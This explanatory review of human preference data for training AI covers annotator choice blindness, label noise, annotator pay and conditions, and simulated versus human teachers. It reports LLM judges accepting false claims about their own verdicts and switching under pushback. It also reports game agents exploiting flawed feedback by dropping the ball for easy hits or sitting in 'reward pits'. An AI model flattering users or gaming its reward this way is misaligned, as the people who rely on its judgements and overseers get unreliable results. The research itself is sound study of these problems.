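In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly switch what a person has chosen and see whether the person notices. In the original version, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other photograph. Most didn't notice the switch. Wu (2026) tried the same thing with preference data in *Aligning to Illusions*.

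Fifty crowdworkers each made 20 comparisons of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. Four of those pages showed the answer the person had rejected. The answer wasn't labeled A or B, and the participant couldn't go back to the original pair.

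Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their switches. One participant chose an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the substituted answer for saying that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

Wu also classified the written reasons by which answer they described:

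| Content of the written reason | Share of switches |
|---|---|
| The participant points out the switch | 9.0% |
| Fits the answer the participant had chosen | 34.5% |
| Fits the substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

A switch counted as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the written reason, so the headline figure includes people who may have noticed but didn't object. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected described what had happened. Some may have assumed that the website had a fault, or that pointing it out wasn't part of the job.

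The result also does not show that people chose at random. Someone can read two unfamiliar answers, prefer one for a good reason and then fail to recognise it on the next page, particularly when both are short and about the same subject. Among the reasons that clearly fitted one answer or the other, 62% fitted the original choice, even though the participant was looking at the other answer while writing, which would be odd if the participant had clicked without reading. Repeating the comparison later, as in self-consistency monitoring, would test more directly whether the choice was stable.

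Annotation software records the choice when the annotator makes it, and normally nobody switches it afterwards, so the 91% is also not an error rate for preference data. The experiment is more relevant to developers who ask annotators to explain or confirm their choices as a way to catch recording errors, because it suggests that most such errors would get through. Professional tools often keep both answers on the screen, which might make a switch easier to spot.

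Wu mentions a recording error in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A scoring bug affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

### Telling an LLM judge that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to explain why that answer was stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

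This test is easier than the one people took, because the model's first reply was still in the conversation. In another version, the first reply gave only the letter of the chosen answer, with no reasoning. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 52%. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the text of their earlier reasons. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, so not all LLM judges have this weakness.

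Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. There is no reason for an automatic labelling program to send such a message, so the result matters more when a person discusses a verdict with the model that gave it and treats a changed verdict as a second opinion.

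### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result to see how much damage wrong labels cause. Reversing 10% at random lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily miss.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose answer A over answer B. Reversing 10% of the labels at random leaves A with 82% of the recorded choices (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A still has the majority, so a reward model can rank the two answers correctly, but the gap between their scores should be smaller. In the table below, the middle two columns come from this example and the last column comes from Wu's experiment.

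| Labels reversed | Recorded choices for A | Gap between A and B | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the experiment, the average gap halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The training signal can therefore be much weaker than accuracy alone suggests.

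Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, but the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests a higher figure. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. Reversing another 10% of labels at random would then raise the error rate only to about 30%, because some of the reversals would correct existing mistakes. This is another reason the first 10% made so little difference.

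Wu also reversed the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the training signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Mistakes on close pairs therefore did the most harm in this experiment, and annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on those pairs.

This is compatible with the noisy-chooser model, in which a mistake between two nearly equal answers does little damage, because the two claims describe different situations. An unsure annotator might pick the worse answer in a close pair 45% of the time, which leaves a weak signal in the right direction. Wu reversed every label in the group, which trains the reward model consistently in the wrong direction. Real hesitation should do much less harm, unless a shared bias pushes most annotators towards the same wrong answer.

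The result is also surprising because a label that contradicts a confident prediction causes the largest adjustment in standard training, so reversing the clearest pairs should do a lot of damage. Wu argues that close pairs contribute more than their share to what the model learns, but that doesn't explain why obvious mistakes did so little harm. Someone should repeat the experiment with another way of identifying close pairs, such as the share of annotators who chose each answer.

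A final test used the damaged reward models to select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. With half the labels reversed, selection did no better than choosing at random. The damaged model's own scores for its selections still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem. The test measured only closeness to the undamaged reward model, and nobody checked which answers people preferred.

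### Whether there is a preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no preference for their labels to reflect, especially on questions about values. Treating every label as either right or wrong assumes that they do. The paper draws on a 1964 study of public opinion, which found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

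The researchers divide annotators' responses into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. Each row shows scores that one person gave the same answer on different occasions.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
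| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the text, the task or the scale | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference still contains some information. Someone who scores the neutral answer 87 may be thinking about its balance, and someone who scores it 54 may be thinking about its evasiveness. Both scores are reasonable, and a developer could learn something by asking about balance and evasiveness separately. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a non-attitude contains no information about values, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight.

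They propose four checks to tell these types apart:

- Repeat the same item at a later time. Very different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask the same thing in different words. A large change suggests a constructed preference.
- Reverse the order of the options, to find people who pick by position.
- Compare answers to different items about the same value, to see whether the person takes a coherent position.

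None of these checks catches a consistent misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all, even if the developer meant the word to include emotional support. Finding that problem requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the word.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers classified only unstable scores. The classification depended heavily on the topic. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so they classified unstable scores for greetings as non-attitudes, although a careless click or a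 slip of the slider would look the same.

Testing whether annotators give the same answer twice is fairly cheap. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between each item and its repeat. That many repeats can identify someone who answers at random but can't rank careful annotators. An annotator who repeats 80% of choices in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on a test of 20 items.

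### Who disappears when inconsistent annotators are removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from *PluriHarms* (2026), 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm changed. In this dataset, 100 people in the United States rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them had rated the prompt above 50, instead of using the average rating.

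The headline figure may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, for a total of 28, or 18.7%. If the headline figure is this sum, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. That 11% needs to be compared with the effect of removing a random half of the annotators, which would also change some close votes.

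A bigger problem is the definition of inconsistency, because no annotator in this dataset rated the same prompt twice. The researchers instead grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that variation by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings.

This measure may partly separate annotators who judge by topic from those who judge by detail. An annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy 10 and a request to stalk a neighbour 90 can look less consistent than one who rates everything about privacy between 70 and 80. The first may simply be paying more attention to what each prompt says.

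The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive ratings. But a developer who removes these annotators also removes many of the people who think the prompts are acceptable. If that is a real minority view, the remaining annotators will be less representative of the public, even though they agree with each other more.

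*PluriHarms* treats disagreement as a sign of different human perspectives. Its models tailored to individual annotators predicted ratings much better than models that assumed a consensus, which would be hard to explain if most ratings were noise. Some of the improvement could come just from learning who tends to give high ratings, but that tendency is also a stable trait.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income and political views explained little of the variation in consistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators wouldn't single out one demographic group. It could still disproportionately remove people who share an opinion. The researchers accept that filtering may discard valid information, and they leave open whether it improves reward models. A safer filter would remove only people who contradict themselves on identical items, and the developer would check whether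 the people removed shared a view.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 answers that language models had written to invented users with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

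The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation can also be low when the answers are all about equally good, because there is little real variation to detect. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their average, so their disagreement looks smaller when measured in points.

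Disagreement was greatest for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, both with an average deviation of 0.60 points. It was lowest, at 0.46, for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The difference is modest, but averaging was least reliable on the topics where a bad answer could do the most harm.

Part of the disagreement was about how strictly to score. One psychiatrist averaged 4.2 and another 3.6. Having the psychiatrists compare pairs of answers would remove a constant difference like this, because a strict and a lenient judge can still prefer the same answer.

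The psychiatrists also differed in what they required of a good answer. On "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the strictest psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores would therefore match neither psychiatrist's standard.

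Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree on principle and that more training would not make them agree. The evidence is good for boundaries, because the scores closely match the rule the strict psychiatrist described, but weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist scored every answer only once, so nobody knows how much their scores would vary on a second reading. The interviews also took place after the scoring, and Wu's participants showed how easily people can give sensible reasons for a choice they never made.

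The psychiatrists' scores for harm are also hard to interpret. The study describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as a sign of greater danger. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest harm scores, so this person may have considered the answers either the most dangerous or the safest.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping each expert's scores separate and sending the most disputed answers for further human review. For boundaries, a developer could also separate the factual question from the policy question. Annotators can reliably check whether an answer states that it comes from an AI, and the developer can decide openly whether every answer should, instead of leaving that to the average of three people's scores.

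## What annotators report about their work, and what they are paid

Logs and hidden tests can show that an annotator hurried or gave two different answers to the same question, but not what the person earned, how long they had waited for the task or whether they understood the instructions. Researchers, unions and journalists have learned these things mostly by asking annotators, many of whom have signed agreements not to discuss their work.

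### Who does the work

Crowdworkers choose short tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Contracted raters work for outsourcing firms such as GlobalLogic and Telus, and many judge search results or chatbot answers for Google. Lawyers, doctors, screenwriters and other professionals take temporary projects from data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, comparing answers in their own field or writing rubrics.

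Crowdworkers often have degrees too. A team led by Ter Hoeven posted a short survey as a task on several European platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, many were highly educated but had trouble finding ordinary jobs, for instance because they were migrants or looked after relatives.

Demand has been moving towards specialists. In autumn 2025, Scale AI cut a team of "generalist" contractors, and xAI dismissed more than 500 annotators as it switched to higher-paid specialists, according to Business Insider. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that experts made up 30% of Prolific's participants by October 2026.

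### From quick comparisons to tasks that take hours

The journalist Josh Dzieza explained this change in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Nobody has a similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

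Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of the feature, describes one of them at length: Katya, a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and then lost her work to AI. She clicked on a LinkedIn post that promised copywriting from $45 an hour. It led to Mercor, where she was prompted to turn on her camera for an AI interviewer called Melvin, and she closed the page because it looked like a scam. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she got an invitation to apply and did the interview. Mercor made her an offer several weeks after that, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

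Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a rubric explaining what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. Katya liked the work and the pay, and she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Two days after she started, the project paused, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over.

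Mercor soon offered her another project, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users. The email came on a Sunday evening and invited her to sign a contract and join an introductory call 45 minutes later. There was less work than people wanted, so everyone rushed to claim tasks when a manager announced a new batch. A third project was almost the same as the first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find questions the model couldn't answer, with no extra time.

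Other professionals do even longer tasks. Mercor asks teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants to invent a company and write a hundred or more documents for it, including emails, minutes and financial forecasts. Another team then uses the documents to set problems that a model will fail. One worker recalled several 16-hour days of writing them.

Almost all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank as a project went on. Another Mercor contractor told Business Insider that the company had closed a project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, describes the same practice across thousands of contracts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in a September 2025 podcast that quality and "having phenomenal people that you treat incredibly well" mattered most to the business.

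### A survey of raters in the United States

The most detailed recent figures on American raters come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity. The union is part of the Communications Workers of America and organises raters at several of the firms involved. TechEquity campaigns for better conditions in the technology industry.

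Between April and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for American annotators in general. Others may have been afraid to respond. One rater told Fortune (2025) that, after he circulated an earlier union survey about pay, GlobalLogic deleted posts about working conditions and said it was firing him for breaking a new rule about internal social channels.

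| Topic | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Pay | A median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week |
| Waiting for tasks | 66% wait at least three hours a week and 26% more than eight; only 30% receive pay when there are no tasks |
| Training and tests | 26% get no pay for training, and 53% get none for qualifying tests |
| Time limits | 69% have an expected time for each task, and more than half of these say it is often too short |
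| Evaluation | 14% find the standards they have to meet completely clear, and 36% find them very unclear |
| Suspension | 31% have had a suspension, which was unpaid for 88% of them |

Unpaid waiting considerably lowers hourly pay. A rater with 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour earns $435. Three additional hours of unpaid waiting would reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Some people can do other things while they wait, so counting every minute would overstate the loss. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own pay this way, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

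Time limits can also reduce pay. A Telus rater described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, the wage two Telus raters mentioned, that works out to $7 for each hour worked. A former worker for Outlier, another platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

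The figures on training are weaker than the study's summary suggests. According to the summary, 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but the detailed breakdown adds up to 83%. That total combines the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more with another 37% who said it happened at least once a month.

Other interviews support what raters say about competing for work. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center describes a project called "Elephant" at Mindrift, a firm that recruits annotators in large numbers. Workers had to post an elephant emoji to show their interest, and those who were slow missed out. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who did annotation for Invisible Technologies said that pay depended on the number of tasks completed and that the competition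 for them was exhausting. These accounts cover different companies and come from different investigators, but all rely on people who were willing to talk.

Google has replied publicly to earlier and similar complaints. It told Fortune that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, employs the raters and is responsible for their conditions. When the Guardian reported on the same workforce, Google said that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", while GlobalLogic declined to comment. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces both responses. If Google is right, careless ratings would distort its measurements but not its training data. They could still affect training indirectly if Google uses those measurements to decide which version of a model to keep.

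### Advertised rates and earnings

Advertisements for professionals quote far higher rates than raters report. PYMNTS lists several of these rates from an October 2026 Bloomberg story. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises an earlier Bloomberg story, says Surge AI offered start-up chief executives up to $1,000 an hour. For the lowest pay, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), an experiment on pay and instructions, cites a 2023 Time magazine report about workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports what GlobalLogic paid for work on Google projects.

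| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | Advertised |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | Advertised |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | Advertised |
| All Mercor contractors | $95 on average | Chief executive's statement, 2025 |
| Raters hired directly by GlobalLogic | About $28–32 | Reported pay |
| Raters on the same assignments, hired through agencies | $18–22 | Reported pay |
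| Raters in the union survey | $15 median | Workers' reports, paid hours only |
| Outsourced text labellers in Kenya | Under $2 | News report, 2023 |

Annotators earn an advertised rate only while they have work, and Mercor's own totals suggest that many of its contractors don't have much. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that by August 2026 the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $930 a week each, which would pay for about ten hours' work at Foody's average of $95 an hour. At that rate, no more than about a quarter of the contractors could be working 40 hours a week. The average rate may have fallen since Foody gave it, which would mean more hours at lower pay.

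### Whether hurried work produces worse labels

Raters say that time limits make them less accurate. Monitoring software may add to the problem. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, told Dzieza that the software could mark time as unproductive and that Mercor might deduct it from his pay. If he didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working, though a rater may also stop typing to read a long answer carefully. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop people from cheating, by which they mean using AI.

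Pay per task encourages speed even without a time limit. At 40 cents a comparison, an annotator who takes 90 seconds earns $16 an hour and one who takes 60 seconds earns $24. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that flat rates penalise slower and more careful annotators. It recommends hourly pay based on how long the work takes in practice.

Laux and colleagues provide some of the best experimental evidence on pay. They randomly assigned 307 people to label images under clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard. Everyone received £4.50, and some people in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy.

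A bonus worth two-thirds of the basic pay raised accuracy by only 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with a vague standard. People given both were the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image. That was 32% longer than the fastest group, who had the vague standard and no bonus.

The researchers assigned the bonus at random, so they could measure its effect, which Liu and colleagues' golden-question experiment could not. But they didn't impose different time limits, so the result doesn't show how many errors come from rushing. The task also took about three seconds. A bonus might have more effect when people can skim two pages of text instead of reading them carefully, or it might only make them anxious. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of human decisions, warns that large bonuses don't necessarily produce better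 work.

### Vague instructions and lost experience

The same experiment is good evidence that vague instructions lower accuracy. People with clear rules also found their instructions more helpful and had trouble with 22% fewer images. One fact checker in the union survey guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of all unusable work, though nobody has measured that share. If a developer has to choose between clearer guidelines and a bonus, the experiment suggests that clearer guidelines are the better choice.

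Clear rules help less when the developer doesn't know the right answer. In an image task, researchers can decide in advance what counts as correct, but a rule about disclaimers could have made the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agree without showing whether disclaimers help patients.

Some raters also have to judge subjects they don't understand. According to the union study, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. Raters could then confidently rate an answer's style without being able to tell whether the answer is true. The effect on Google's data isn't public.

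Turnover is another plausible cause of bad labels, though the evidence is only indirect. Respondents in the union survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and Katya's first project lasted days. New annotators have to learn the guidelines and will probably make more mistakes at first. Lambert reports that buyers discard more of a vendor's early batches. Inexperience may be part of the reason, but the instructions are also still changing then. Separating the two effects would require labels from new and experienced annotators who worked under the same instructions.

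### Answers from chatbots

An annotator who is short of time can ask a chatbot for help. One retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for a task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question that would stump them. She then used another chatbot to check whether the question sounded like AI and to make it sound more human.

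Andrew Lauzon, who rates answers for Google through GlobalLogic, said that his employer told raters to ask Google's Gemini model about anything they didn't know instead of researching it themselves, so that they could finish in five minutes. A rater who does this may be using Gemini to check Gemini's own answers, in which case any mistake the model makes consistently would pass as correct.

The available figures on how common chatbot use is mostly cover written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for free text. Of these, 44 had noticed answers from language models, and the share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. The usual clues were a style that sounded like AI and unusually fast work, so these reports are partly suspicions. Researchers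 may also have missed many cases, because no reliable detector exists.

Velutharambath and colleagues cite two more direct estimates. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Self-reports may be too low, since people have a reason to hide that they used a model. Even among the 155 researchers who took Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, nine said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

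None of these figures measures how often annotators let a chatbot choose between two answers. Annotators may be more tempted to use a chatbot for written tasks, because writing takes longer than clicking. But a developer would have more trouble detecting a chatbot's choice than its writing, because a click has no style. Written justifications like those Wang and colleagues collected might reveal some cases, although a chatbot can write those too.

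*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled text on subjective questions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded language models against the assisted labels, the models looked much better. For some labels, their F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher than with labels from unaided people.

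These crowdworkers were shown the model's suggestions and could reject them. An annotator who secretly pastes in a model's verdict may not read the item at all, which would save time but could move the labels even further towards the model's. The developer would then be paying human wages for synthetic preference data.

### Why the best records stay private

Developers and their suppliers could answer many of these questions from their own records of time, pay and agreement between annotators, but few publish those records. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to release the data they buy.

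Anthropic used to say more about its annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose and collect training data, notes that in its 2022 research Anthropic reported the annotators' location, age, education and ethnicity, and said it hadn't filtered them by agreement. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic described data workers' tasks in general terms and said that outside platforms engage and manage the workers.

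Competition is probably one reason for the secrecy, since a rival can learn from a rubric what a company is trying to teach its next model. Subcontracting is another, because the developer has the labels, the vendor knows what it charged, and a staffing agency may be the only firm that knows what the annotator earned. Publishing pay and hours could also help workers who want the developer to share legal responsibility for their conditions, a demand made in the union study.

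Wang and colleagues published far more than most, but they don't report how much annotators earned per hour or how long they waited for work. They describe only the policies of their vendor, Scale AI, which sets pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs. To reduce unpaid searching, it limits new sign-ups and matches annotators with jobs.

Confidentiality agreements limit what annotators can say about their work. One Mercor agreement allows them to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers are so worried about breaking these agreements that they replace projects' code names with their own in public forums, where a project code-named "Raven" becomes "Poe".

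Outsiders can't check whether better pay produces better labels in commercial work. GlobalLogic could begin to check by comparing the accuracy of people who did the same assignments at about $30 and about $20 an hour, using items with known answers, although the two groups may have differed in experience as well as pay. Outsiders also can't tell why data goes unused. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model, but the cause could be bad labels or a training team that wasn't ready to use them.

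The companies' records may mislead them too. Chris told Dzieza that he turned off the timer while he read instructions and when he went over the limit, because he was afraid of losing his place on the project. Suppose a task takes five hours and the limit is three and a half. Someone who does the last hour and a half with the timer off goes unpaid for 30% of the work, and the log records the task as completed on time. A manager who trusts the log will conclude that the limit is reasonable and may shorten it again.

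## Simulated teachers compared with people in games and robot control

Most studies of how agents (programs that play a game or control a robot) learn from preferences use simulated teachers, because people get tired, need to be paid and may ask a chatbot for help. Researchers can also look up the rule behind every simulated label. A few studies have trained the same agents on labels from people as well, to check whether the results are the same.

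### The case for simulation

The same training program can succeed in one run and fail in the next by chance, so researchers repeat each experiment several times, which multiplies the number of labels they need. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of using preferences and four amounts of feedback, from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, for agents trained on nine Atari video games. Each combination was run three times, making 324 runs and just over a million comparisons. Labelling them all would take a person about 1,400 hours at the paper's estimated rate of 750 an hour. The researchers used a simulated teacher for most of their experiments and hired people for a few.

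People also have to be available while the agent is learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried collecting all the labels at the start, and some agents learned bizarre behaviour. One that played Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. People therefore need to keep judging the agent's latest behaviour. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with people, they received a new batch of clips about every six hours.

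Another advantage of simulated teachers is that researchers know the exact reward function behind the feedback, so they can measure how much of the intended reward the agent earns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who created *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for these methods, point out that nobody has direct access to a person's reward function.

In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) defends the use of simulation. The study tests a method in which annotators choose between clips and also mark the moments that decided their choice. Karalus calls the lack of real annotators a weakness, but argues that a small study with human participants couldn't have shown the gains with statistical confidence. The results support this argument. Even with ten runs per method and a perfect teacher, the improvement was conclusive for only one of three simulated robots. Those runs used 42,000 comparisons, which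 would take people 35 to 58 hours at three to five seconds each, plus the time to mark the moments.

The marks in this experiment came from a program that analysed an agent already trained to control the robot. The experiment shows that the method can use good marks, but not whether people would mark the same moments or how long they would take. Karalus expects the marking to require more mental effort and to make annotators less frustrated, but a simulated teacher can't test either prediction.

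### Adding human errors

Lee and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a teacher to pick the clip with more reward every time, so B-Pref includes five imperfect versions:

| Imperfection | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Chooses with the noisy-chooser formula (β = 1), so it often gets close comparisons wrong |
| Short memory | Gives each moment 10% less weight than the one after it |
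| Skipped questions | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward |
| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are similar |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the comparison |

In a clip of 50 steps, the version with a short memory puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods often did poorly with random noise or mistakes. Ties and skipped questions were much less harmful, and for a four-legged walking robot they led to better results than perfect answers. A tie may be more useful than a forced choice when the difference between two clips is trivial.

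Researchers can combine these imperfections to make a more lifelike teacher. However, every version judges clips by the same reward function, which it may apply badly. Unlike these simulated teachers, people also consider things the function leaves out and try to influence what the agent will do next.

### Contractors against a perfect teacher

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were among the first to compare simulated teachers with people on a large scale. They hired contractors to watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and pick the one in which better things happened. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Each simulated robot required 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

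The simulated teacher usually did a little better than people. On most of the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On most of the games, human labels performed similarly to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and they often matched 3,300 simulated ones. In Q\*bert, a game about jumping between coloured blocks, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing.

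People did clearly better than simulated teachers with Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. They also did well in Enduro, a racing game. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has trouble learning from the game's score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they taught did better than one that learned from the score.

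Reward shaping, or giving credit for steps towards a goal, worked less well for Ibarz and colleagues, whose agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. Agents trained on contractors' feedback did better than those trained by the simulated teacher in one game, Beamrider, about as well in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Part of the problem was that the contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by giving the simulated teacher various error rates. Errors at the contractors' rate made little difference in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Simulation is useful for this test because researchers can't ask people to mislabel exactly 10% of comparisons.

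The contractors also rewarded the wrong things. In Breakout and Pong, they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points. The agent could then sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because it got an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore a dangerous maze, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues call the result of such feedback "reward pits", in which an agent keeps repeating something useless.

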